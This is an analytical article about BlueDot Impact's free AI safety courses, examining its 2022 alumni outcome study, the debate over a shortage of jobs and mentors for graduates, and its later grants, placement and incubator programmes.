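# BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses and the shortage of jobs and mentors for their graduates

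## How the courses began, and what became of the 2022 students

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the research, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The courses began in Cambridge, England, in 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken them. The courses are meant to bring people into the field, so they should be judged mainly by what their students go on to do. People have long disagreed about whether the field has enough jobs and experienced supervisors for these students.

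Technical researchers in AI safety study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, known as alignment, and how to detect dangerous abilities before a system is released to the public. Others in the field work on law and policy, known as AI governance, or run the organisations that employ the researchers. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, argues that the risks could be existential, meaning they threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. The field was small when the courses started. About 400 people worked in it full-time in 2022, about 300 of them on technical research.

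Newcomers usually enter AI safety in stages. They take an introductory course, try a short project or a bootcamp, compete for a fellowship and then apply for paid posts. Hardly any of these stages existed in 2021. In a fellowship, a newcomer works under a mentor, who is an experienced researcher or manager. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, most fellowships last about three months, while the short options include a three-day hackathon, a seven-day bootcamp and BlueDot's own 30-hour project sprint. Fellowships reject most applicants. SPAR, a part-time online programme, took about 20% of those who applied to three to five of its projects for autumn 2025, and MATS, which pays a stipend, took about 5% for summer 2026.

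### The reading group and Ngo's curriculum

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Nobody had made clear whether members needed to know machine learning, the technique of training software on data that underlies modern AI, and beginners had nowhere else to go. People turned up, could not follow the conversation and did not come back. The experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas, so the meetings served them badly too, and attendance stayed low.

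Beginners elsewhere had little more to go on. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. Forum posts come in no teaching order, and a beginner cannot easily tell a foundational piece from a half-formed one. Conversations took up researchers' time and put off anyone afraid to ask a basic question. Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer who ran a reading group in Cambridge before he ran the course, had taken this slow route. He wrote in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), a short memoir for his old college's magazine, that he had needed four years to reach the forefront of the field.

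In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organiser at the local effective altruism group EA Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo. Ngo, a doctoral student at Cambridge and former research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, offered to put together a curriculum. Between January and March 2021 they tried it on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, led the other. The trial was partly training, since Erwan wanted the ten to lead discussions in later rounds.

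Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May Erwan opened a second round to public applications. Erwan expected about 50 and received more than 250, perhaps partly because of lockdowns.

Some people already in the field thought the course was pointless. They said that serious newcomers had always managed with the source material, and that anyone that persistent would probably become a good researcher anyway. The organisers answered that able people could better spend the months it takes to build a syllabus alone, and that the field would eventually need many more workers than self-study produced. Another worry was that a course about AGI would inspire students to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers were reassured by the applications, most of which expressed an interest in safety work. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they also judged that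 their courses could add little to the attention AGI already had. The objection about persistent newcomers is harder to dismiss, and is discussed again with the outcome figures.

### How a cohort worked

AGI Safety Fundamentals was a cohort course, in which small groups did set readings and met regularly with a discussion leader, called a facilitator. In the version Ngo prepared for early 2022, groups of four to six met for 90 minutes a week. An optional opening lecture covered machine learning. The group then spent a week on what AGI might be and when computers might become powerful enough for it, and a week on how a trained system could end up with the wrong goals. That second week introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which much of the field's writing relies on. Outer alignment is the problem of writing a reward signal that captures what the designers want. Inner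 alignment is the problem that a system may learn some other goal even when the signal is right.

The readings then covered how such failures might turn into catastrophes, followed by possible remedies. Students read about training AI on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and mathematical theories of how an AI system relates to its surroundings. The last week of readings covered governance. Several weeks later, students presented their own projects.

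The summer 2021 round had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. The organisers ranked participants by their knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, and put those with similar rankings in the same cohort. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Attendance in a few cohorts fell to zero, while other cohorts thrived. Participants rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 on average and the written exercises 5.7. Facilitators seldom brought up the exercises, so many participants skipped them.

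Eighty-three participants filled in the feedback form at the end of the course. On average, they put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. The "before" figure relies on memory, but it suggests that the typical student already leaned towards the career on arrival.

Bernardi began running the courses in 2021 and meant to continue his own research, but meeting demand for the courses soon took up his time. The organisers offered facilitators £800 each for the 2022 round but still struggled to find enough, and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. In August 2022 Bernardi, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. Bernardi says the seed grant came from a philanthropic foundation, which he does not name. It was probably the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, because Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact*, which records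 a further £300,000 in June 2023, mentions Open Philanthropy's support in June 2022.

### The study of the 2022 students

In May 2024 BlueDot Impact published Erwan's account of what became of the students on the 2022 alignment course, which Erwan and Bernardi had run while still at EA Cambridge. The organisers made offers to 342 of 450 applicants (76%) and spent roughly £440 per student. Erwan counted 18 of the 342 as already working on AI safety when they joined, and 123 were working on it about full-time by 2024.

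BlueDot based the starting count on application forms, which had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and the applicant's career plans. For the 2024 count, staff searched each person's LinkedIn page, personal website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and added answers from a January 2024 survey of alumni. BlueDot gives no response rate for the survey and no rule for borderline cases. This kind of search misses people who have no public profile and may count people whose profiles overstate their work.

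BlueDot reports a rise from 5% to 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%. This error is small. It matters more that the denominator is the number of offers. The organisers had no reliable record of attendance in 2022 because they relied on a form that facilitators mostly ignored. Some of the 342 surely dropped out early, so the share among people who finished the course may have been higher than 36%. Some of the 123 may also have attended only one or two sessions, or none, in which case the course cannot have done much for them.

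If all 18 of the original workers stayed in the field, 105 of the 123 were newcomers. BlueDot grouped these 105 by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and either intended to do something else or had no plans. The other 85 had said they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting in.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,500 in total. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 newcomers, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 who had stated no such plan. Either sum would be small compared with a year's salary, though neither includes the students' time or the cost of any later training. The £7,500 figure also generously credits the course with all 20, as Erwan does in the post's conclusion. In the body of the post, Erwan writes only that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course. "Most"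 could mean as few as 11, which would raise the cost to about £13,700 each.

The study appeared on the discussion site LessWrong in June 2024 as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). Its title originally described the percentages as people "having an impact". A reader objected that a person can work on AI safety without having an impact, or the reverse. BlueDot changed the wording to "working on AI safety", which is what the search had measured.

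### How much of the change the course caused

The course should be judged by its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the students did and what they would have done without it. A count before and after cannot measure this, because some of the changes over those two years might have happened anyway. BlueDot had no comparison group, though staff could have searched online in the same way for the roughly 108 applicants who received no offer. The comparison would have been imperfect, since the organisers presumably turned down the weaker applicants, who would have found it harder to get into the field in any case. But if a quarter of them had been working on AI safety by 2024, the 36% would be much weaker evidence of the course's effect than if almost none had been.

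The answer depends heavily on this missing number. Of the 342 students, 324 were not yet in the field. If one in five of those would have entered it by 2024 without the course, about 65 of the 105 newcomers would have come anyway. The course would then account for the other 40, at a cost of about £3,800 each. If the share was just under a third, the course would account for none of the newcomers.

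Many of these students may well have entered the field without the course. People apply for a course like this because the subject already interests them, and most had read a book or several posts on AI safety beforehand. The field was also growing fast, from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 by 2025. Several of its larger employers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, date from 2023. A student who finished the course in spring 2022 would have found more openings in 2023, regardless of what they had read in the meantime.

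BlueDot tried to deal with this in its estimate of 20, which is better than the headline percentage because it doesn't credit the course with every newcomer. Erwan compared each person's plans in January 2022 with what they later did, and also read the survey answers. The weakness of this method is that ChatGPT came out ten months after those plans and changed many people's minds about AI. Bernardi himself had expected AI safety to remain a niche subject well into the 2020s. Someone who wasn't considering an AI safety career at the start of 2022 might well have been considering one a year later after reading the news, and might still have credited the earlier course when BlueDot asked.

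The estimate could also be too low. People who want to enter a field often never do, and some of the 85 with tentative plans might have given up without a group that expected them each week. Applicants also have a reason to overstate their interest, so a few of the 85 may have been less sure of their plans than they wrote. Readers can't tell how many from the published figures.

BlueDot was also judging its own course. Erwan had run it, led the organisation that grew out of it and wrote up the results. BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists a "Case for Support" for 2024 to 2026, also by Erwan, dated three weeks after the study. People with a stake in the result therefore decided who counted as working on AI safety and whose career the course had changed, and nobody outside BlueDot checked a sample of those decisions. This is not evidence of bad faith, and BlueDot was open about how it had reached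 its numbers.

BlueDot makes a more modest claim about the 85 who had already wanted the career. It says that the course helped them find good roles sooner and equipped them to do more in those roles. This is plausible, as students in the 2021 round had reported much the same. One expected that, without the course, they would have spent another year or two reading papers now and then, and another said that it had brought valuable reading forward by months or years. However, the organisers selected these remarks, and saving time on reading is not the same as starting a job earlier. BlueDot did not estimate the time saved, but the gain could be large. If the course brought each of the 85 into full-time work six months sooner, it added more than 42 years of work to the field, at a cost of about £3,500 per year of work, even if the 20 are not counted. If it saved them a month each, it added about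 seven years.

BlueDot also expected its later courses to do better than the one it had studied. By 2024 it was recording attendance, breaking up cohorts that had become too small, and employing Teaching Fellows, paid facilitators who led between five and ten courses each after passing a mock discussion. Running the logistics of a course had taken one person three months of full-time work in 2022, but now took about a fifth of one person's time. These changes are good reasons to expect better and cheaper teaching, but better teaching may not put more people into the field. BlueDot's website now says that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, which cannot be compared with the 36% because the period and the definition have both changed.

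All of these estimates count a graduate's job as a gain to the field. That is right if the job would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less able. But if several good candidates were competing for it, the course may have done little more than change who got it.

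## The argument that training outruns posts and mentors, 2022 to 2024

Applicants were already competing hard for AI safety jobs when the 2022 students finished their course. Over the next two years, several people in the field argued that programmes for beginners were producing more job seekers than employers could hire or mentors could supervise.

### How the complaint arose

The people most involved in AI safety were at first enthusiastic about the Cambridge course, according to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, which dates from around the end of 2021. Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research liked both its content and the students it attracted, and Hubinger had taken 14 of those students into a new mentorship programme. That programme showed how few people one mentor can help. Hubinger spent seven hours a week in meetings, first seeing all 14 students for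 half an hour each and later seeing only seven of them for an hour each. Hubinger thought that no existing organisation could grow quickly and suggested founding a new one to take in newcomers.

By early 2023, a researcher who had spent a year and a half at the organisation FAR AI had commented on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, a list of proposals from a retreat in December 2022. The commenter thought the field's biggest shortage was of senior researchers. Programmes such as AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS were bringing in many juniors, the commenter said, but the large AI companies could hire only a few a year. New organisations could have hired more if they had had experienced people to lead them. Many juniors who couldn't find jobs became independent researchers, living on grants and working without supervision, and the commenter doubted that this would make them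 senior researchers. Two newcomers replied. One said there were no positions for people in their situation. The other had spent nine months building skills and a few more working alone, and had come close to a job in London but didn't get it.

A clinical psychologist who interviewed 14 recent arrivals heard much the same. Only two had a financially stable job in AI safety, although many had applied for numerous posts and fellowships. The interviewees often named AGI Safety Fundamentals among the things that had helped them, but it had not led to paid work for most of them. The psychologist concluded that there were far more juniors than the field could absorb. The sample probably leaned towards people who were struggling, because the invitation had said the interviews would be about their problems.

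In May 2023 MATS published a reply to critics who said that training programmes were creating more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, and called this a real concern. That September an applicant raised the problem with the advisers at 80,000 Hours, describing fellowships with 6 to 31 applicants per place. Abigail Hoskin, in *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, agreed that the shortage of mentors was frustrating and wrote that it reduced the value of one more person trying to enter technical research.

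Eight days later, an employer made the best-known statement of the problem. Marius Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, which studies AI models for dangerous behaviour, and was hiring. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire, perhaps enough to staff a handful of new organisations. Hobbhahn guessed that the field as a whole had between 2 and 20 times as many able people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher one covers those who could contribute within about six months with decent mentorship, which was itself scarce. Hobbhahn admitted that neither figure had a solid method behind it, and that having founded an organisation created a bias in favour of new ones.

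Hobbhahn had also applied for several posts himself in 2022, as he described in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023). He was doing a doctorate in machine learning, had read widely about AI safety and had heard that the field needed researchers, so he expected to find a job easily. He reached the final stage several times and never received an offer. He guessed that most technology companies working on AI safety got more than 100 applications for each post.

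### Whether another graduate means another applicant

Together, these complaints form an argument that courses increase the number of people who want a post but not the number of posts, which depends on how many mentors, managers and organisations there are. By this reasoning, a graduate who gets a post mostly takes it from somebody else, and the people who miss out are left worse off.

The study of the 2022 students gives some support to the first step, since BlueDot credited the course with bringing in 20 people who had not planned on a career in AI safety. But the course can have added to the competition only as far as it changed what people did, so a critic can't easily argue both that it made no difference and that it brought too many people into the job market.

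Some graduates also never apply for AI safety jobs. A civil servant may take the course to write better AI policy, and a software engineer may use it at a company that isn't an AI safety organisation. Hoskin told the disappointed applicant that people who had learned machine learning could advise policymakers or move into information security, and that the shortage of mentors was much less severe in governance. MATS counts alumni who go back to universities or industry as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment, or gain skills that could get them hired later. This standard is reasonable in principle but lenient, since someone who wanted an AI safety job, failed to get one and returned to their old employer with a few new skills would meet it.

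### What limits the number of posts

There is fairly good evidence that a shortage of supervision limits hiring. Hubinger's programme showed that mentors have limited time, and employers who were turning away good people gave a lack of mentors as a reason. Money also limited hiring. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a large source of grants, and employers told Hobbhahn that they had rejected people because they lacked funding.

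Replying to Hobbhahn's post, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said that staff time also limited funding. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but she was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research and could not assess every plausible proposal. New organisations took especially long to assess, and Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding the same person's training. Training grants were therefore easier to get than grants that would have created jobs for the people trained.

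Hobbhahn responded to the shortage of mentors by saying that "great mentors don't fall from the sky". Every senior researcher was once a junior, and some newcomers have managed people in other industries and could supervise others early on. Many of the best potential mentors had comfortable jobs at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on beginners. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn to mentor. Hobbhahn said he would also welcome more training programmes. MATS could point to three groups started by its alumni that were hiring, including Apollo.

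These replies show that the number of mentors can grow, but it takes time. One person who replied to the FAR AI researcher guessed that the best juniors could lead teams after a year or two of research. That is optimistic for a typical graduate of a part-time course, who may have done no research. In *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, a forum discussion from August 2023, the commenter Péter Drótos accepted that nobody can grow a field arbitrarily fast, but asked whether competing for places on the most selective programmes was still the best use of talented people's time.

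Employers could also be short of staff while turning away large numbers of applicants, because the applicants often weren't the kind of people they needed. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for MATS. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted experienced people who could run many experiments quickly. Small organisations approaching 20 staff needed people who could manage staff and projects, but too few were arriving from other fields or moving up from research. Hardly any employers wanted inexperienced researchers whose main strength was developing new theories, yet many such people were applying to MATS and similar programmes.

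The claim that extra applicants cannot raise the number of posts is weaker for experienced managers, because one who joins a growing organisation may make it possible to hire several researchers. According to yams and colleagues, good managers are plentiful in the wider job market, and organisations often successfully hire ones with little background in AI safety. They might learn what they need from an introductory course, and the MATS team suggested BlueDot's. The surplus argument is therefore much stronger against courses that attract students hoping to become researchers than against those that attract people with ten years of management experience.

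### What an extra candidate is worth

Even if the number of posts is fixed, a larger pool of applicants could still be useful by letting employers hire better people. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explored this with a simple simulation that drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the best with the second best.

The result depends on how ability is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. The gap between the top two applicants then shrinks as the pool grows, and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, which for the height of adult men would be about two centimetres. Once an employer has 100 applicants, each further one adds very little. If ability instead follows a log-normal distribution, a few people are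 far better than everyone else, as with incomes. With the spread used in the simulation, the gap between the top two then grows as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain somebody exceptional, and the best applicant becomes harder to replace.

80,000 Hours suspected that difficult research was closer to the second case but was very unsure. The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, because real employers cannot measure ability exactly and may pick the wrong person. It also drew later applicants from the same pool as earlier ones, and a course that brings in weaker candidates would improve hiring less.

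The gain is even smaller when an employer fills many posts at once. With the log-normal spread, if an organisation hires ten people from one large pool, the gap between the tenth-best and eleventh-best candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the best and second-best. A course graduate who only just gets hired has therefore displaced someone almost as good. An exceptional graduate adds much more, and a few of them could justify a programme, provided they would not have applied without it.

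Hobbhahn's own rejections are mild evidence that competition helps employers. He often knew who had got the job, and each time he thought the organisation had chosen correctly. 80,000 Hours points out that the runner-up for a job is free to do something else useful. In a crowded field, though, the runner-up may take another post and displace a third person, and so on until somebody gives up. The benefit of adding a strong candidate is then roughly the difference between that candidate and the person who gives up.

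### Who bears the cost

An experienced machine learning engineer who had led a team and taken AGI Safety Fundamentals replied to Hobbhahn's post. They had been doing independent alignment research full-time for about a year and a half, with a small grant, while one organisation after another turned down their applications. They were tired of working without colleagues and were thinking of going back to an ordinary machine learning job part-time. They later added that the discussion had put them in touch with a good position. The search had still been long, and someone without savings or a grant might have given up much sooner. The psychologist who interviewed newcomers heard of talented people who had given up in this way.

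Students give up little to take the course, which is free and takes a few hours a week. They give up much more if they later leave a job or spend a year on independent research in the hope of being hired. BlueDot is partly responsible for those decisions if it leads students to think that jobs are plentiful, but much less so if it tells them plainly how few applicants succeed. Hoskin advised entering the field through universities or ordinary software engineering, which leave people with a good career if AI safety does not work out.

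### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are looking for work in a field and 200 mentors can each take on three juniors. There are then 600 places, so 400 people miss out.

Now suppose that courses double the number of job seekers to 2,000, and that 50 of the new 1,000 are experienced enough to mentor. The field then has 250 mentors, who can take 750 juniors. Including the 50 new mentors, 800 job seekers find work, which is 200 more than before. The other 1,200 miss out, three times as many as before.

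Each newcomer who can mentor accounts for four places, their own and those of three juniors. If *m* of the 1,000 newcomers can mentor, 1,400 − 4*m* job seekers are left out. That number stays at 400 only if 250 newcomers, a quarter of them, can mentor. With 150 new mentors, the share of job seekers left out stays at 40%, but the number doubles to 800.

The shortage eases over time if juniors become mentors. In the case with 50 new mentors, suppose that 75 of the 750 juniors become mentors after a few years. Each promotion opens four places, the junior's old one and three under the new mentor, so another 300 people find work. That still leaves 900 without a place, even if no new applicants arrive. The example also assumes that there is enough money to pay everyone and that all juniors need the same amount of supervision.

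Much of the dispute may come from counting different things. Someone who wants more people working on AI safety would call the courses a success because of the 200 extra workers, while someone advising applicants would urge caution because of the 800 extra people without a place. Both would be right, and both should favor recruiting people who can mentor. If another 50 of the newcomers could mentor, 200 more people would have work and 200 fewer would miss out, without the courses teaching any more students.

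## BlueDot's expansion and its move into grants and placement, 2025 to 2026

BlueDot Impact kept growing while others argued about whether the field had too many job seekers. It counts 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 people in all by 2026. The total was about 7,000 around April 2026, when BlueDot also wrote that "training alone isn't enough". It had reached 12,000 by early December, according to *AGI Strategy*, the page for BlueDot's main course. About two in five of all the people BlueDot has taught therefore took a course in those eight months. BlueDot does not say how many of them finished, or whether someone who takes two courses counts twice. Double counting could inflate the totals, because most students start with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

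BlueDot had only four full-time employees in September 2025, according to its job advertisement *Tech Lead*. A former employee had built an AI tool that cut the work of reviewing 1,000 applications from ten days to two. BlueDot had also begun offering courses monthly, and students could finish AGI Strategy in five days instead of five weeks. Discussion groups had about eight people, up from four to six in early 2022.

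In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to BlueDot of $25.6 million over three years. Good Ventures lists the grant as general support, meaning that BlueDot could decide how to spend it. By September 2025 BlueDot had raised a total of $35 million, all of it from Open Philanthropy. By late 2026 BlueDot had raised $71 million and had 20 staff, a new headquarters in San Francisco and a plan to employ 50 people within a year.

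### A workforce in five layers

BlueDot rethought its courses after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a model whose scores in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. It interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and found that they disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about criminals and terrorists tended to want governments to control the training of powerful AI, while people more concerned about concentrated power preferred to let many groups train it as society improved its defenses against attacks.

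BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" instead of picking a side. The idea comes from nuclear safety and aviation, and it means using several independent safeguards that back each other up. If each of five safeguards independently let through one threat in five, about one in 3,000 would get past them all. The protection is much weaker if the safeguards share a flaw.

BlueDot's five layers are:

- **Prevent:** stop reckless or hostile groups from building unacceptably dangerous systems, for example through treaties or controls on computer chips.
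- **Detect:** find out what a system can do before it causes harm.
- **Constrain:** keep a system under control even if it has dangerous abilities.
- **Withstand:** make society harder to hurt, for example through better cybersecurity and pandemic defences.
- **Adapt:** manage the economic and social changes that advanced AI brings.

BlueDot argued that, since nobody knows which layers will hold, the field needs people in all of them, including treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists. It wanted to build "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". It planned a two-hour introduction called Future of AI, four foundational courses (AGI strategy, governance, technical safety and defensive engineering) and advanced programmes on particular problems. By November 2026 it was running all the foundational courses except defensive engineering,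 as well as one in biosecurity.

The wider definition of the field partly answers the complaint about jobs, because many of these people would not work for AI safety organisations. Governments employ negotiators, for example, and universities employ economists. But BlueDot's interviews with experts are better evidence about what work needs doing than about whether someone would pay for it, on which they provide hardly any evidence. BlueDot reports asking how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how costly it would be to control, how fast it would spread, whether it would favour attackers and how much evidence governments would need before acting. None of these questions concerns how many people employers could hire.

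### The targets

In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said it aimed to raise $30 million that year, find high-impact jobs for 1,000 people and teach "millions" about AI safety. By September it was aiming to teach about 100,000 people a year through its Future of AI course by 2027, and to place more than 4,000 in AI safety work. BlueDot raised $25 million in 2025, but has not published how many people it placed that year or how many have taken Future of AI. Students take the course on their own, so it needs no facilitators and could reach 100,000 people a year with enough advertising. Because the course takes only two hours, presumably few of them will go on to apply for AI safety jobs.

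The target for the whole field is far harder to meet. In late 2025 BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said that the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. It gave no calculation for the higher figure. To reach it in about five years at a steady rate, the field would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year and add more than 50,000 workers in the final year alone. By the counts given earlier, which use a narrower definition, the field multiplied by about 1.4 a year between 2022 and 2025.

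After the first year, growth appears well behind this schedule. In an October 2026 podcast listed by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. If the number was 2,500, the field would now have to grow about 2.5-fold each year to reach the target.

Growth at 2.2 times a year would also require a lot of supervision, because every ten people in the field would have to take in 12 newcomers a year. If one mentor can supervise three juniors, as in the example above, four of the ten would have to be mentors. But more than half of the ten would have joined within the past year, so nearly all the others would have to be mentors. Funding would be an obstacle too. At $100,000 per worker, a modest figure for technical staff, a field of 100,000 people would cost $10 billion a year. The target may be a fair statement of what safety requires,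 but students can't rely on it as a forecast of how many jobs there will be.

### Grants

BlueDot now pays some people to do AI safety work, and had awarded $12.6 million in grants by late November 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* breaks down most of that sum by four kinds of grant. The averages here are calculated from its totals.

| Kind of grant | Size | Total awarded | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
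| Rapid | up to $20,000 | $4.3 million | 1,359 | about $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | $5.3 million | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Seed | $20,000 to $200,000 | $1.5 million | 19 | about $79,000 |
| Media | $20,000 to $200,000 | $803,000 | 11 | about $73,000 |

Rapid grants grew quickly. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post from early in the year whose title gives the total so far as $50,000 and the aim as $150,000. By November the total was about $4.3 million. An earlier BlueDot Impact scheme repaid course participants for expenses such as web hosting, but did not normally pay them for their time. Rapid grants can cover time and living costs, though the average grant would support someone for a few weeks at most. BlueDot Impact usually decides on an application within about five days.

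Career transition grants come closer to creating jobs. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, they pay people to work full-time for a set period on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Recipients might produce research, fill gaps in their skills or test whether a career suits them. An earlier version of the scheme also offered introductions to people in the field and regular meetings with an adviser. That would help with the isolation that independent researchers described in 2023, but an adviser who checks on someone's plans does not replace an experienced researcher who supervises their work. When the grant ends, the recipient still needs an employer or another funder.

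*The Bridge*, BlueDot Impact's early plan for these grants, said the field's biggest bottleneck was "getting the right people to go all-in", rather than ideas or funding. By the right people, BlueDot meant those with a strong record in another career. Many people had already gone all-in by 2023 and could not find a job, but a field can lack experienced people while turning away beginners. BlueDot's reason for the grants is therefore compatible with the surplus argument. The plan fits the evidence about employers' needs fairly well, but it offers little to the typical beginner on a BlueDot course.

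### Placement, programmes and new organisations

BlueDot also tries to get its students hired. Its course page, *Technical AI Safety*, describes "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. These introductions can save employers time and help them find candidates they would have missed, but they do not increase the number of jobs unless an employer had left one unfilled for lack of a good candidate.

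BlueDot runs full-time, in-person programmes for people who have already decided to work in the field. The longest listed in BlueDot Impact's *Programs* is the Deep Field Fellowship, eight weeks in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid for. It next runs in February and March 2027. In Incubator Week, potential co-founders spend five days testing an idea and can receive up to $200,000. BlueDot also planned to host 10 to 20 entrepreneurs at a time from mid-2026 while they built new organisations, according to its *Head of Operations* job advertisement.

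BlueDot's interest in founders began with an experiment in late 2025. It had launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund, and within two months had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot invited a few of them to incubator weeks and made $130,000 in grants for a tool to assess risks for AI insurance and for work on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

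BlueDot then tried what it called a startup studio, in which it chose a problem before looking for a founder. It wanted "serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent" because it believed past success best predicts future success. The first problem it chose was the supply of protective equipment for a pandemic. In an engineered pandemic, workers who deliver food, water and power might stay at home unless they had good respirators, and BlueDot found no stockpiles for these workers in the United States. Staff spent three weeks on the subject and interviewed more than 50 experts. They knew of fewer than ten people working on it full-time, and estimated that stockpiles for North America would cost between $1 billion and $20 billion.

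Of everything BlueDot has added, helping to start organisations does the most to address the shortage of jobs, at least in principle. A founder who has run a company can manage people, and a company that succeeds will hire. BlueDot wanted capable generalists to join these companies as early employees, which would give some of its less experienced graduates a way into the field. But the companies need funding. BlueDot thought philanthropists were the most likely source of money for protective equipment and was still testing whether pandemic insurance could become a business. It has not published how many of the organisations it helped to start are still running, or how many people they employ.

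Other organisations have moved in the same direction. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* offers newcomers the chance to work under Erwan on founding a company or on field-building, such as recruiting a particular group of talented people into AI safety. Kairos, which supports people entering the field, wrote in 2026 that many people were switching from research to generalist work. It also found that support for early-career people was producing results much faster than it had expected. This finding is some reason to doubt that BlueDot should prioritise founders so heavily over juniors, although Kairos was judging its own programmes and referring to their most talented participants.

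### The advice to start from a problem

In September 2026 Erwan described BlueDot's strategy in "What we're building at BlueDot", writing in the subtitle that the most important problems still needed owners. Two months later Li-Lian Ang, also of BlueDot, published "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* summarizes the advice by saying that newcomers should start with a problem they want to solve rather than with the list of vacancies.

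Someone who follows this advice and starts a useful project does not take a job from another applicant, and can show an employer finished work instead of a course certificate. One contributor to *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, an online discussion of similar advice, described handing over a whole organisation to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. The volunteer then improved it much more than the contributor would have.

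BlueDot offers some help in choosing a problem. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) mapped the main gaps in defences against pandemics to guide people who want to start projects. They argued that the necessary measures exist but lack teams to carry them out. For people who want to map a field themselves, BlueDot Impact's *A playbook for field strategy* recommends reading widely, sharing a draft with experts and aiming for 50 calls in the first 50 days of full-time work.

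That method suits a person with savings, confidence and something to offer the experts. It also takes up the time of those experts, who are already in short supply. If 1,000 graduates followed it, they would make 50,000 calls, or about 20 for every person in a field of 2,500.

The advice gets around the shortage of vacancies, but it leaves most graduates to create their own jobs. They still need an income, colleagues and someone experienced to tell them when they are going wrong, which an employer would normally provide. BlueDot supplies the income for a few. It has made 114 career transition, seed and media grants, so even if each went to a different graduate, they would have reached fewer than one in 100. The advice is good for an experienced engineer or manager who knows a problem well, but it could lead a recent student with no savings into the kind of unsupervised independent work that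 had already left people stuck in 2023.

BlueDot should make that difference clear to applicants, but it does so only partly. On its technical course page, it says that fellowships are competitive and promises help in getting one, but gives no acceptance rates. On its home page, it invites people to "build a career in AI safety, fast".

### What BlueDot says about its graduates

That invitation appears above the claim that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. In 2025 BlueDot used a different measure, saying that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". In 2026 it says on its technical course page that "100s" of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Outsiders could examine how BlueDot counted the 2022 students, but it has published no definition of an impactful role or a high-impact job, and no method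 for any of these later figures.

The claims are hard to reconcile if they all describe full-time work on AI safety. In 2025, 1,000 graduates would have been half of the 2,000 people BlueDot thought were in the field. BlueDot may have taught a large part of the field, but it also teaches biosecurity and may have counted jobs outside AI safety. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan thought were working in the whole field. "100s" would normally mean fewer than 1,000, or less than a tenth of the graduates, so the number working in the field would have fallen or stayed flat while the total number of graduates doubled.

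The three figures more likely measure different things. An "impactful role" might include a fellowship, a part-time position or a government job in which AI is one subject among several. The 25% may also cover only some cohorts, since thousands of the graduates finished too recently to have six-month outcomes. It may cover only survey respondents. Any of these choices could be defensible, but they would lead to very different conclusions about a student's chances.

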